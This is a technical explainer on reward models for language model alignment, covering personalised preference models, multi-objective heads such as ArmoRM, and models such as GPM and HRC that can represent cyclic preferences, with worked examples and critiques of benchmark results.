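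Two-way choices are sometimes more informative than this. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied populations with two types of people, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. They proved that with at least five answers, the pooled win rates determine both sets of scores and the size of each type in all but exceptional cases. This is plausible because five answers give ten win rates for nine unknowns, while four give only six win rates for seven unknowns. One exception is a population split equally between two types with exactly opposite preferences.

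This result is of little use for a typical reward-model dataset, because it requires the win rate for every pair in a fixed set of answers, and most answers in such a dataset appear in only one comparison. It also covers only two types. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, cites a proof that even complete rankings of five answers can't always identify a mixture of three types.

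With richer labels, developers can recover average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes that one annotator of each type judges every pair, and its training loss counts only unanimous verdicts. In the example with A and B, five annotators can represent the population, with three favouring A by 2 and two favouring B by 10. The probability that all five choose A, divided by the probability that all five choose B, is e^(3×2 − 2×10), or e^(−14). Taking the logarithm and dividing by five gives −2.8, which is exactly the average utility gap.

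The five annotators would agree on B only about once in 590 attempts and on A about once in 700 million. The calculation also assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is right for each type, because it estimates how much people care from how rarely they choose the other answer.

### Inferring a user's preferences from their choices

Most of the recent methods collect several choices from each person and use them to predict that person's other choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each user by a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that stands in for the missing context. An encoder network takes a few of the user's past comparisons, with the choices marked, and outputs a probability distribution over z. A second network uses a sample of z to score each new answer, and the scores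 enter the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

The developers train both networks together to predict the user's remaining choices, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of z close to a fixed starting distribution. Besides the comparisons themselves, they only need to know which ones came from the same annotator. The model can rank P above T for one user and T above P for another without anyone writing "parent" or "medical student" in the data.

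Poddar and colleagues tested this with simulated users who judged answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the test kept only pairs on which they disagreed. A standard Bradley-Terry model based on GPT-2 scored 49.8%, the distributional model 49.6%, and the latent-variable model 74.7%. The first two had no information about the user, so their accuracy had to be near 50%. With Llama 2 7B, the latent-variable model reached 76.4%. Its accuracy fell to 61.5% when there were four types of user.

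Raw scores for different values of z had very different scales, which causes trouble when a single policy learns from all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the answer's expected win rate against other answers for that user. This is also a Borda count, but it averages over other answers for one person rather than over people with different needs.

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design. Its encoder averages its representations of the user's choices, so it can handle any number of them. In a synthetic test with two types of user, accuracy rose from 75.2% with no past choices to 80.0% with one, 88.2% with three, 93.6% with five and 97.2% with ten.

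The starting point is 75% because the two types agree on half the pairs and disagree on the other half, so a model without user information gets all of the first half right and half of the second. These users make no errors, so a single choice on a disputed pair would identify the user's type. A perfect method would therefore average 87.5% after one randomly chosen comparison, compared with the 80.0% that Kobalczyk and colleagues measured. In Poddar and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, asking about the pairs that revealed most about z halved the number of questions needed for the same performance.

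Two methods deal with sparse or unclear evidence about a user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) increases the influence of z on the score when the user's choices give a strong signal and reduces it when they don't. *P-GenRM* (2026), which personalises a generative reward model, groups users into prototypes and refines the prototypes with the users' past choices, partly to help with new users who have given little feedback.

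### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a simpler structure. A network computes a list of features φ(x, y) for each answer, and user h has a list of weights w_h, so that

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

During training, the network learns the features and each rater's weights together, from many raters' choices labelled with anonymous rater IDs. Nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, which is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution.

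A few features can represent a lot of disagreement. Two are enough for the earlier example of three groups that rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the first feature is 1 for A and 0 for the others, and the second is 1 for B and 0 for the others, then weights of (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −2) give the three rankings. One feature would not be enough, because changing its weight can only stretch, flatten or reverse a single order. However many features there are, each user still has one score per answer, so the model can't represent a cycle in one person's preferences.

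Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. The model, based on Gemma 1.1 2B, had to learn its own features from the choices. With 32 learned features and ten choices from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their other choices correctly. Accuracy improved slightly with more choices, and 30 were enough for the model to adapt well.

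Retraining only the last layer of a standard reward model on the same ten choices worked no better than leaving the model unchanged. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned from pooled data don't capture the differences between users. Another possible reason is that the last layer has far too many weights for ten examples to determine. Barreto and colleagues also put the ten choices in the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which predicted no better than chance. Both language models date from 2024, and a taste for adverbs is unusual to infer, so this is weak evidence about current models.

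On Poddar and colleagues' UltraFeedback test with four types of user, the feature model scored 61.6% and the latent-variable model scored 61.5%. Barreto and colleagues note that this test uses the same users in training and evaluation, so it doesn't measure how well either model adapts to new users. In a more realistic experiment, they replaced the simulated users with 8 or 10 existing reward models trained on human preferences. They held out each reward model in turn as the new user and fitted that user's weights to 50 choices. The feature model matched or beat the standard model in most cases.

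Their theory also implies that with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many comparisons each rater makes, and only adding raters can remove it. For a fixed budget, their error bound is lowest with one comparison per rater. But the bound covers only the gap between performance on the training data and on the whole population, not whether each rater's weights can be inferred from the data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that with one two-way comparison per rater, the differences between raters can be impossible to detect. A sensible dataset therefore has many raters who each make several comparisons.

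Bose and colleagues proposed LoRe at about the same time. It also gives users personal weights on shared directions, but it finds those directions within the representations of an existing reward model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe by separating the preferences users share from those on which they differ, so that developers can examine each part. Both methods are meant to be more accurate than the existing model on datasets of diverse preferences, such as PRISM and Community Alignment.

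*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models became less accurate when users' past interactions were simply added to the input. A user's history doesn't state what they want from the current answer, so the model has to infer it. The paper also tests a "planner" that turns the history into a list of criteria for the current question and passes them to the reward model.

All these methods describe a person, but the deciding context can change for the same person. A medical student might want T before an exam and P when explaining vaccines to a young cousin. If neither the prompt nor the history shows which situation applies, one set of personal weights must average over the student's two needs, just as a standard reward model averages over different people.

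## What do several reward heads add?

Barreto and colleagues give each user personal weights on a shared list of features. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, scores each answer on 19 objectives, and a gating network sets their weights based on the prompt rather than the user. The weights can therefore differ between a medical student's exam question and the same student's request for something to read to a young cousin.

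### How ArmoRM scores an answer

ArmoRM learns from ratings as well as comparisons. Developers often convert ratings into pairs, which loses the size of the gap between them. Two answers rated 5 and 1 get the same label as two rated 3 and 2. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) saw no good reason to discard that information.

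They started from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They froze this network, the "backbone", and put 19 heads on top of it. Each head is a weight vector w_i, which gives the score

r_i(x, y) = w_i · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token, as in an ordinary classifier. Training makes each score as close as possible to the raters' figure for that objective, measured by squared error. With the backbone fixed, this is ordinary linear regression, and it ran on a CPU.

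The ratings came from eight datasets. HelpSteer supplied five objectives (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and UltraFeedback another five, including helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Five more concern code, one concerns safety, and three are general scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Most answers have ratings for only a few objectives, so the loss skips the missing ratings. The two helpfulness objectives stayed separate because people rated HelpSteer's answers and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's, under different instructions.

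Most of the 19 scores tend to be higher for longer answers, so any weighted average of them would favour length. To prevent this, the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective:

r'_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity.

The researchers chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The same λ_i then applies to every prompt.

The gating network is a small network with three hidden layers. Its input is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which the backbone computes anyway on its way to the answer. Its output is a list of weights, g(x), none of them negative, that sum to 1. The final score is the weighted sum

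R(x, y) = g(x) · r'(x, y).

Nobody labels the right weights for a prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the heads and trained the gate on ten sets of comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(R(x, A) − R(x, B))).

The number β, which training also adjusts, converts gaps between scores into log-odds. The gate learns whichever weights best predict the annotators' choices.

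### The vaccine explanations with three heads

Suppose a smaller model has heads for accuracy, depth and plainness. The gate weights them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for a parent, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for a medical student.

| Answer | Accuracy | Depth | Plainness | Score for the parent | Score for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (plain) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| T (technical) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

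The preference reverses although neither answer's ratings have changed. If accuracy keeps a weight of 0.3 and the other two heads share the remaining 0.7, P wins once the weight on plainness is above about 0.35.

The gate can only do this if the prompt gives some sign of who the reader is, so several heads don't solve the problem of hidden context.

The gate has less control over the preference probabilities than over the order of the answers. With β = 4.2, the parent's gap of 0.33 corresponds to an 80% preference for P, but the student's gap of 0.27 corresponds to only 76% for T. Because the weights must sum to 1, the gate can't scale up every weight for a prompt where people have stronger preferences. It has to move weight towards objectives on which the answers differ more.

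### Still one number per answer

Since every head is linear, the 19 heads and the gate can be combined into one formula:

R(x, y) = w(x) · h(x, y),

where w(x) is the average of the 19 corrected weight vectors, weighted by g(x). An ordinary classifier has the same formula with a fixed w. For any one prompt, then, ArmoRM is a Bradley-Terry model with a single score per answer, and the triangle condition applies. It can't represent the curious adult's cycle among P, M and T.

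The gate also doesn't make it possible to represent orderings that a classifier never could. R is a function of the prompt and the answer, and a classifier with a large enough trainable network can compute that function directly. When the backbone is frozen, the gate does add flexibility because it lets w change with the prompt, but w can only be a mixture of 19 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

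ArmoRM's design does make some preferences easier to learn. A classifier has to learn how a stated context and the answer interact, whereas ArmoRM builds in that interaction by multiplying the answer's scores by the gate's weights.

People can also see and change the weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward model that bases 40% of an answer's score on helpfulness and 60% on its length. A developer who saw this could move all the weight to helpfulness. In a more practical use, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixed pairs of ArmoRM's objectives in chosen proportions to train a small Llama model, then tested the model on five objectives, three of which were not used in training.

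### Preferences that no setting of the weights can produce

A multi-head model can only give more weight to a quality if it has a head for it. ArmoRM has no head for plainness. The closest of its 19 objectives is complexity, which the parent wants less of.

The gate can't represent this wish because its weights are never negative. Suppose the example used complexity instead of plainness, with scores of 0.1 for P and 0.8 for T. T would then score higher on accuracy, depth and complexity, so it would win under every setting the gate can produce. The most the gate can do for the parent is give complexity a weight of zero. A developer could set a negative weight by hand, or add a second head with the opposite sign.

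Verbosity is the exception because of the correction. If the gate puts a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness (λ = 0.5) and 0.4 on correctness (λ = 0.2), the total weight on verbosity is −(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2), or −0.38. The gate can change the size of this penalty only by moving weight between objectives with different values of λ.

Linear weighting can also make it impossible for a compromise to rank first. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives. If the first objective has weight w and the second 1 − w, the answers' totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the third answer never comes first. A reader might still prefer it because it's the only one that scores above zero on both objectives. A rule that ranked answers by their lower score would choose it.

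A balanced answer with scores of (0.55, 0.55) would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55, so the result depends on the rating scale. The original compromise would also win with equal weights if we took the square root of each score, getting 0.67 against 0.5 for each of the others. ArmoRM has no such step, because its heads are trained to predict the raters' scores and the gate adds them up. An ordinary classifier can give the compromise the highest score, so a model with fixed head scores can represent less than a single flexible head.

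In practice the heads' scores aren't entirely fixed, because the prompt is also part of their input. The helpfulness head could score P higher when the prompt mentions a child, even with the weights unchanged. But it is unlikely to have learned this if raters judged few answers with a particular reader in mind.

Heads with different names can also measure much the same thing, which makes their weights less useful. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a newer model that scores accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity from 1 to 5. They had a language model damage 200 good answers in one respect at a time, and people checked the edits. Whichever quality was damaged, its own score fell the most on average. But making answers less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, so moving weight from one of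 these scores to the other would hardly change how the model judged those edits.

### Do the extra heads improve accuracy?

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the improvement over the Bradley-Terry model came from reasoning, where the score rose from 86.4 to 97.3, and from difficult chat questions, where it rose from 65.1 to 76.8. The score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9.

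The training data also changed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the heads from that of the data. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArmoRM's heads learned from 585,400 rated examples and its gate from about a million more. The gate's data included 80,000 pairs from research on checking mathematical reasoning step by step, which might explain part of the gain in reasoning.

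Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison of regression and Bradley-Terry training in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five attributes, then said which answer was better and by how much. Both kinds of training could therefore use the same prompts and answers, each with labels collected for it. The regression models follow the HelpSteer design, in which a linear layer predicts the attributes and a fixed weighted sum combines them. Because no gate adjusts the weights, stating who the reader is can change the ranking of the answers only by changing their attribute scores.

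All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether annotators called the chosen answer slightly better, better or much better. With this weighting, Bradley-Terry training did about as well as regression, and using one after the other worked best. The four extra attributes did not improve accuracy. But each RewardBench pair has one fixed winner, so the benchmark can't test whether those attributes would help when the preferred answer depends on the reader.

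Another advantage of regression is that each score has a meaning on its own. A helpfulness score of 4 means "perfectly helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", so developers can discard every answer below a chosen level. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no fixed meaning. But rating answers separately misses some small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

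Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry head and several rating heads together on a shared backbone, minimising the sum of the two losses. Unlike in ArmoRM, the backbone changes during this training, so each task can improve the hidden states that the other uses. With Mistral 7B and the smaller of two datasets, the average of the rating heads scored 79.9 on RewardBench, up from 66.0 when the heads were trained without comparisons. Training on ratings also raised the Bradley-Terry head's score with Gemma 2B from 64.2 to 71.0, even though that score didn't use the rating heads' outputs.

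That second result comes from richer training data, because the finished scorer is an ordinary classifier with one head. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also added a gate to an 8B version of their model, which then matched ArmoRM's RewardBench score with 20,000 rated examples and 80,000 comparisons, about a sixteenth of ArmoRM's data.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* includes a control that comes closer to isolating the effect of using several heads. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with the Bradley-Terry loss and froze them. They had two stronger language models rate the answers in 9,400 pairs on the five qualities, then trained five heads to predict the average ratings. The final score is the unweighted mean of the heads' outputs. The control is a single head trained to predict the mean of the five ratings directly.

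Averaged over four benchmarks and two model sizes, the Bradley-Terry models scored 61.9%, the single head 66.4% and the five heads 67.0%. The single head used the same ratings and hidden states as the five, so separate heads account for only about 0.6 of the 5.2 points gained. The small difference isn't surprising, because in plain least-squares regression the mean of five fitted heads equals one head fitted to the mean rating. These heads can differ from that because their loss penalises large errors less heavily, their outputs are bounded, and the researchers tuned each one separately. The equivalence doesn't hold for ArmoRM because its weights change with the prompt.

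The same tests included ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-8B, a single-score classifier of the same size. The classifier scored 2.4 to 7.4 points higher on all four benchmarks. This shows that a gate and 19 objectives aren't enough to beat a well-trained single head, but the two models' training data differed, so the result isn't evidence against using several heads in general.

### What ArmoRM's internals show

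If ArmoRM judged different qualities by different means, the difference might be visible in its internal computation. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-8B on about 695 RewardBench pairs, grouped under helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. It applies the reward head to the hidden state after each layer to show how the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers builds up.

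In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network for every group. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, between 64% and 78% on average, and the point varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf also listed the ten components that contributed most to the score in each group. Skywork's lists were nearly the same for all four groups, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00, where 1 means identical lists. ArmoRM's overlaps were 0.43 to 0.67.

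Nadaf attributes these differences to ArmoRM's several objectives and its gate, but the evidence for that is weak. The analysis leaves out the gate, because it uses the plain mean of the 19 heads as ArmoRM's reward direction. The heads also can't have changed how the backbone's layers process an answer, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the backbone before fitting the heads. The differences must come from the direction used to read the hidden states or from the separate training of the two backbones. Comparing ArmoRM's heads with the original Bradley-Terry head on the same backbone would help to distinguish these two explanations.

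A component that contributes a lot to the score may not be important to the result. When Nadaf swapped components' activity between the preferred and rejected answers in ArmoRM, the effects were almost unrelated to the measured contributions, with an average rank correlation of −0.03. This test used only one pair from each of three groups.

### Learning the heads from comparisons

Ratings for many objectives are expensive, and they cover only the qualities that someone thought to ask about. Two methods from 2025 instead learn the heads from ordinary comparisons.

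In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others. Each direction becomes a head. By their formula, swapping the chosen and rejected answers would leave the directions the same, so the heads mostly describe how answers differ. Each head can count for or against an answer, so the method considers both signs of each direction.

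A few examples from a new user then set the weights. A head's weight is proportional to e^(−loss), where the loss measures how badly that head alone predicts the user's choices. Luo and colleagues tested this on five categories from Pitis and colleagues' dataset of preference reversals, including user-friendliness and scientific rigor, using five examples for each. With a reward model based on Gemma 2B, accuracy rose from 71.4% with one trained head to 90.0% with 100 weighted heads.

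Much of that gain came from fitting weights to the examples, since a hundred random heads weighted in the same way reached 84.8%. With a stronger backbone based on Llama 3 8B, the single head scored 84.4%, the better of two sets of random heads scored 87.5%, and the learned heads scored 93.1%. The learned heads aren't labeled, so a developer who wants plainer answers can't look up the right weight and has to supply examples in which the plainer answer is preferred.

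Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learn the heads and a gate together from comparisons. Their gate, which they call a router, weights the heads' predicted probabilities instead of their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ g_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B)).

This changes what the model can represent. Suppose three equally weighted heads each score A, B and C as one of the three groups of annotators did in the earlier cycle, giving 4 to the first choice, 2 to the second and 0 to the third. A model like ArmoRM, which averages the scores, would give every answer 2 and predict a three-way tie. MiCRo averages the probabilities instead, which reproduces the cycle with its 59% majorities.

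After this first stage, Shen and colleagues keep the heads fixed and adjust the router with 50 examples per criterion in which the prompt states what the user cares about. For each example, the router learns to put more weight on the heads that predicted the choice well.

With a 3B backbone, MiCRo averaged 78.3% on pairs from HelpSteer2 and 82.2% on Pitis and colleagues' dataset. A single head scored 76.3% and 65.9%, and the larger ArmoRM scored 71.1% and 84.0%. MiCRo had trained on examples from both datasets, so ArmoRM's 84.0% suggests that its named objectives carry over well to criteria such as clarity and humor. The single head's low score on the second dataset is partly due to its training data. When Shen and colleagues trained the models on a large general collection of comparisons instead, the single head reached 80.0% on that dataset and MiCRo 81.1%.

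## Which models can represent a preference that depends on the rival answer?

A model that subtracts one answer's score from another's can't represent the preferences of the curious adult, who prefers M to P, P to T and T to M. MiCRo can represent some cycles like this because it averages the probabilities from several heads, but only weak ones. Any ranking of the three answers agrees with at most two of the adult's three preferences, so under any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. If the three preferences are equally strong, each can hold at most two-thirds of the time. The adult's preferences each hold 80% of the time, for a total of 2.4, so MiCRo can't represent them either.

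Pairwise preference models and the General Preference Model (GPM) can represent a preference that depends on the rival answer. GPM processes each answer separately, as a classifier does, but assigns it several numbers instead of one.

### Models that read both answers together

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both answers as one input and outputs the log-odds that the first answer is preferred to the second. Its output for one pair does not constrain its output for another. With enough capacity, it can therefore represent any set of pairwise probabilities, including cycles, and a different set for each stated context.

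The curious adult's rule is simple for a model that takes both answers as input. If answers P, M and T have difficulty levels 1, 2 and 3, the adult prefers the harder answer when the gap is one level and the easier answer when it is two levels. A classifier can't apply this rule because it receives only one answer at a time, so it can't measure the gap.

Whether a pairwise model learns such a rule depends on the data. Typical datasets don't contain a whole cycle for any prompt, so the model would have to learn about small gaps from some prompts and large gaps from others, then combine the two.

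Zhang and colleagues object in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the design of these models is often arbitrary. One version joins the prompt and the two answers with separators and puts a classification head on the last token. Another tells a language model that it is an expert rater, asks it to output 1 or 2, and uses its raw score for one chosen token as the log-odds.

The order of the answers also affects the result, because a language model processes text from left to right. For example, a model might give A a 70% chance of winning when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. Shuffling the order during training reduces this effect, but Zhang and colleagues say the output remains highly asymmetric. A developer can remove the asymmetry by running both orders and averaging A's two log-odds, but this doubles the computation. In this example, the average gives A about a 55% chance.

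Comparing every pair among K answers takes K(K − 1)/2 runs of the network, so 500 answers need 124,750 runs, compared with 500 for a classifier. A knockout tournament would need only 499, but its winner can depend on the schedule. With the adult's three answers, whichever one sits out the first round wins the tournament. For example, if M plays P first, M wins and then loses to T, but if P plays T first, P wins and then loses to M.

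### How GPM gives each answer a vector

GPM runs the network once per answer, like a classifier, but its head outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version each vector has two numbers. If A's vector is (a₁, a₂) and B's is (b₁, b₂), A's log-odds score against B is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the two answers only changes the sign of GPM's score, a property called skew-symmetry. The order of the answers therefore can't affect the preference GPM predicts, and an answer compared with itself always gets a preference probability of 50%.

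The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, the difference between two ordinary scores.

GPM can represent a cycle when the vectors point in different directions around a circle. For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from A to B, measured counter-clockwise. An answer therefore beats any rival less than half a turn counter-clockwise from it. The curious adult's three answers fit at equal distances around the circle:

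| Answer | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| M (in between) | 0° | (1, 0) |
| P (plain) | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| T (technical) | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) |

For M against P, the score is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5), or 0.866. P's score against T and T's against M are also 0.866, so each preference holds 70% of the time. The three log-odds add up to 2.60, whereas in a Bradley-Terry model they must add up to 0. Multiplying all the scores by 1.6 raises the preferences to the adult's 80%, and multiplying them by 5 raises them to 98.7%.

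The same formula can fit some transitive preferences that a Bradley-Terry model can't. In an earlier example, annotators preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time. Angles of 0°, 60° and 120° give all three pairs a score of 0.866, and a scale factor of 2.54 turns that score into a 90% preference. GPM's extra flexibility can therefore help even if nobody has cyclic preferences.

In practice GPM uses up to eight numbers per answer, arranged in pairs. Each pair of numbers gives the answer a position in its own plane. GPM applies the formula in each plane and takes a weighted sum:

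s(A, B) = Σ λ_k(x) · (score of A against B in plane k).

A gate computes non-negative weights λ_k(x) from the prompt. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, they don't have to sum to 1, so the gate can strengthen every preference on prompts where people agree more.

The full vectors have length 1, which limits the scores. The training loss divides the scores by a constant, 0.1 in the experiments. Without this division or larger weights, even an exact quarter turn would give a preference of only 73%.

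### Can GPM represent every set of pairwise preferences?

Zhang and colleagues prove that GPM can exactly reproduce any table of log-odds between n answers if each answer has a vector of 2n numbers. The proof stores the table in the vectors. The first n numbers in an answer's vector are 0 except for a 1 in that answer's own position. The last n list every other answer's log-odds against it, divided by two. When GPM combines the vectors of A and B, it adds two halves of the same log-odds, which gives the value in the table.

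The vectors in this proof get longer as the number of answers grows, but a trained GPM has vectors of fixed length. With 100 answers there are 4,950 pairs, while vectors of eight numbers contain only 800 values in total. A pairwise preference model doesn't have this restriction because it can compute each pair's score separately. GPM is less flexible, but it needs to run the network only 500 times for 500 answers, and each comparison then takes only a little arithmetic.

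To test GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, whose answers have ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. They looked for sets of three answers in which each answer beat the next on a different criterion, and the last beat the first. For example, A might be more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more truthful than A. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each, on which they trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models based on Gemma 2B.

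GPM predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly in all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A model that gives each answer a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in each cycle right, or 66.7%. The test pairs were different from the training pairs but came from the same dataset, so the result is good evidence that GPM can fit cycles but weaker evidence that it could recognise a cycle among answers to a new prompt.

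These cycles also arose because the criterion changed between comparisons and the input didn't state it. If it had, a Bradley-Terry model could have represented all three preferences. The test therefore shows that GPM can represent preferences that depend on an unstated criterion when the pair of answers determines that criterion, but not that anyone's preferences are cyclic when the criterion stays the same.

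### Separating the ranking from the cycles

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which Huang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, adds an ordinary score to GPM:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic(A, B).

The first part is a Bradley-Terry model and the second is a GPM. Huang and colleagues base this design on a theorem from game theory that any skew-symmetric set of preferences splits in exactly one way into a ranking part and a cyclic part. An answer's score in the ranking part is its average log-odds against all the answers, counting 0 against itself, and the cyclic part is what remains.

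For the curious adult, each answer wins one comparison and loses the other by the same amount. Every average is 0, and the cyclic part contains the whole preference. But the cyclic part can also be large when there is no cycle, as in the example where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 90% of the time each:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
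| B over C | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 2.20 | 2.93 | −0.73 |

In the cyclic part alone, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A's actual lead over C is smaller than the ranking part implies.

The two parts of a trained HRC also overlap. They separate cleanly only if the vectors in the cyclic part average zero, because otherwise some answers do better overall than others in that part. Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one of their models and acknowledge that its cyclic part may contain some ranking information.

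### An answer that beats every member of a cycle

Huang and colleagues' main argument for a separate ranking score is that a GPM with one plane can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose the curious adult sees a fourth explanation, N, that is better than M, P and T. In the model, N beats only the answers less than half a turn counter-clockwise from it, and no half-circle contains M, P and T together.

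Two planes are enough to represent both the cycle among M, P and T and N's wins over all three. M, P and T can form their cycle in the first plane and share a single position in the second. If N is at the centre of the first plane and a quarter turn clockwise from the others in the second, it beats them all without changing the cycle.

Huang and colleagues also claim in their theorem that, however many planes a GPM has, there is some cycle for which it cannot represent an answer N that beats every member. Their proof places the members in the same positions in every plane. That doesn't establish the claim, because a GPM with two or more planes could produce the same log-odds by using one plane with a larger scale, leaving another free for N.

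The claim still holds for exact log-odds if the cycle is more complicated, such as one whose members go once around the first plane, twice around the second, and so on. Representing those log-odds takes every plane, and any added answer's scores against the members must sum to zero, so that answer can't beat them all.

HRC solves the problem by giving N a high enough ranking score. The implementation limits the size of ranking scores, so this works only if the limit is high enough for N's score to outweigh the cyclic part. HRC is a GPM with one extra plane, in which one of the two numbers is the ranking score and the other is constant. A slightly larger GPM can therefore represent everything HRC can, but HRC may learn rankings more easily.

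In an experiment that supports this, Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer to the UltraFeedback cycles that beat the other three on all the chosen criteria. Three of the six pairs then included the best answer, and the other three formed the cycle. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, the level a model reaches by learning the best answer and guessing on the cycle. It then rose towards 100% as models learned the cycle. HRC reached 75% faster than a GPM with four numbers and had a higher final accuracy. A GPM with two numbers failed to learn the cycle.

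### What benchmark scores show about cycles

Zhang and colleagues reported that GPM clearly beat the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, especially with a small network. Huang and colleagues later trained both models again, along with HRC. Both teams used versions of the same collection of about 80,000 comparisons, with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B as starting points:

| Model | 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 2B, Huang and colleagues | 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 8B, Huang and colleagues |
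|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.9 | 79.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| GPM, two numbers | 80.3 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| GPM, four numbers | 80.4 | 80.8 | 91.6 | 91.1 |
| GPM, best size | 82.3 (six) | not tested | 91.9 (eight) | not tested |
| HRC, best size | not tested | 82.2 | not tested | 92.0 |

GPM's lead over Bradley-Terry at 2B fell from 7.4 points to 1.2. GPM's scores with two and four numbers hardly changed, but the Bradley-Terry score rose by 4.9 points, so most of the original lead seems to have come from a weak Bradley-Terry baseline. Huang and colleagues didn't test the six-number version, which had scored highest in the original results, but only by about 2 points.

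RewardBench 2 is harder, because a model must pick the best of four answers on most questions. At 8B, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 70.10%, the better GPM 70.08% and the better HRC 70.95%. HRC gained about 4 points on factual accuracy and on staying focused on the question, but lost about 4 on mathematics. At 2B, the averages were 55.93% for Bradley-Terry, 56.40% for GPM and 57.63% for HRC.

Huang and colleagues highlight the "Ties" category, which tests whether a model ranks several equally valid answers above the wrong ones. At 8B, HRC scored 74.51% there and the Bradley-Terry model 73.53%. These percentages match 76 and 75 correct out of 102, a difference of one question.

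HRC's lead in the average is also small compared with the effects of other changes to the model. Huang and colleagues included a gate and a limit on vector length to improve the model, but removing the gate from the larger 8B version raised its average from 70.67% to 71.04%, and removing the limit instead raised it to 71.25%.

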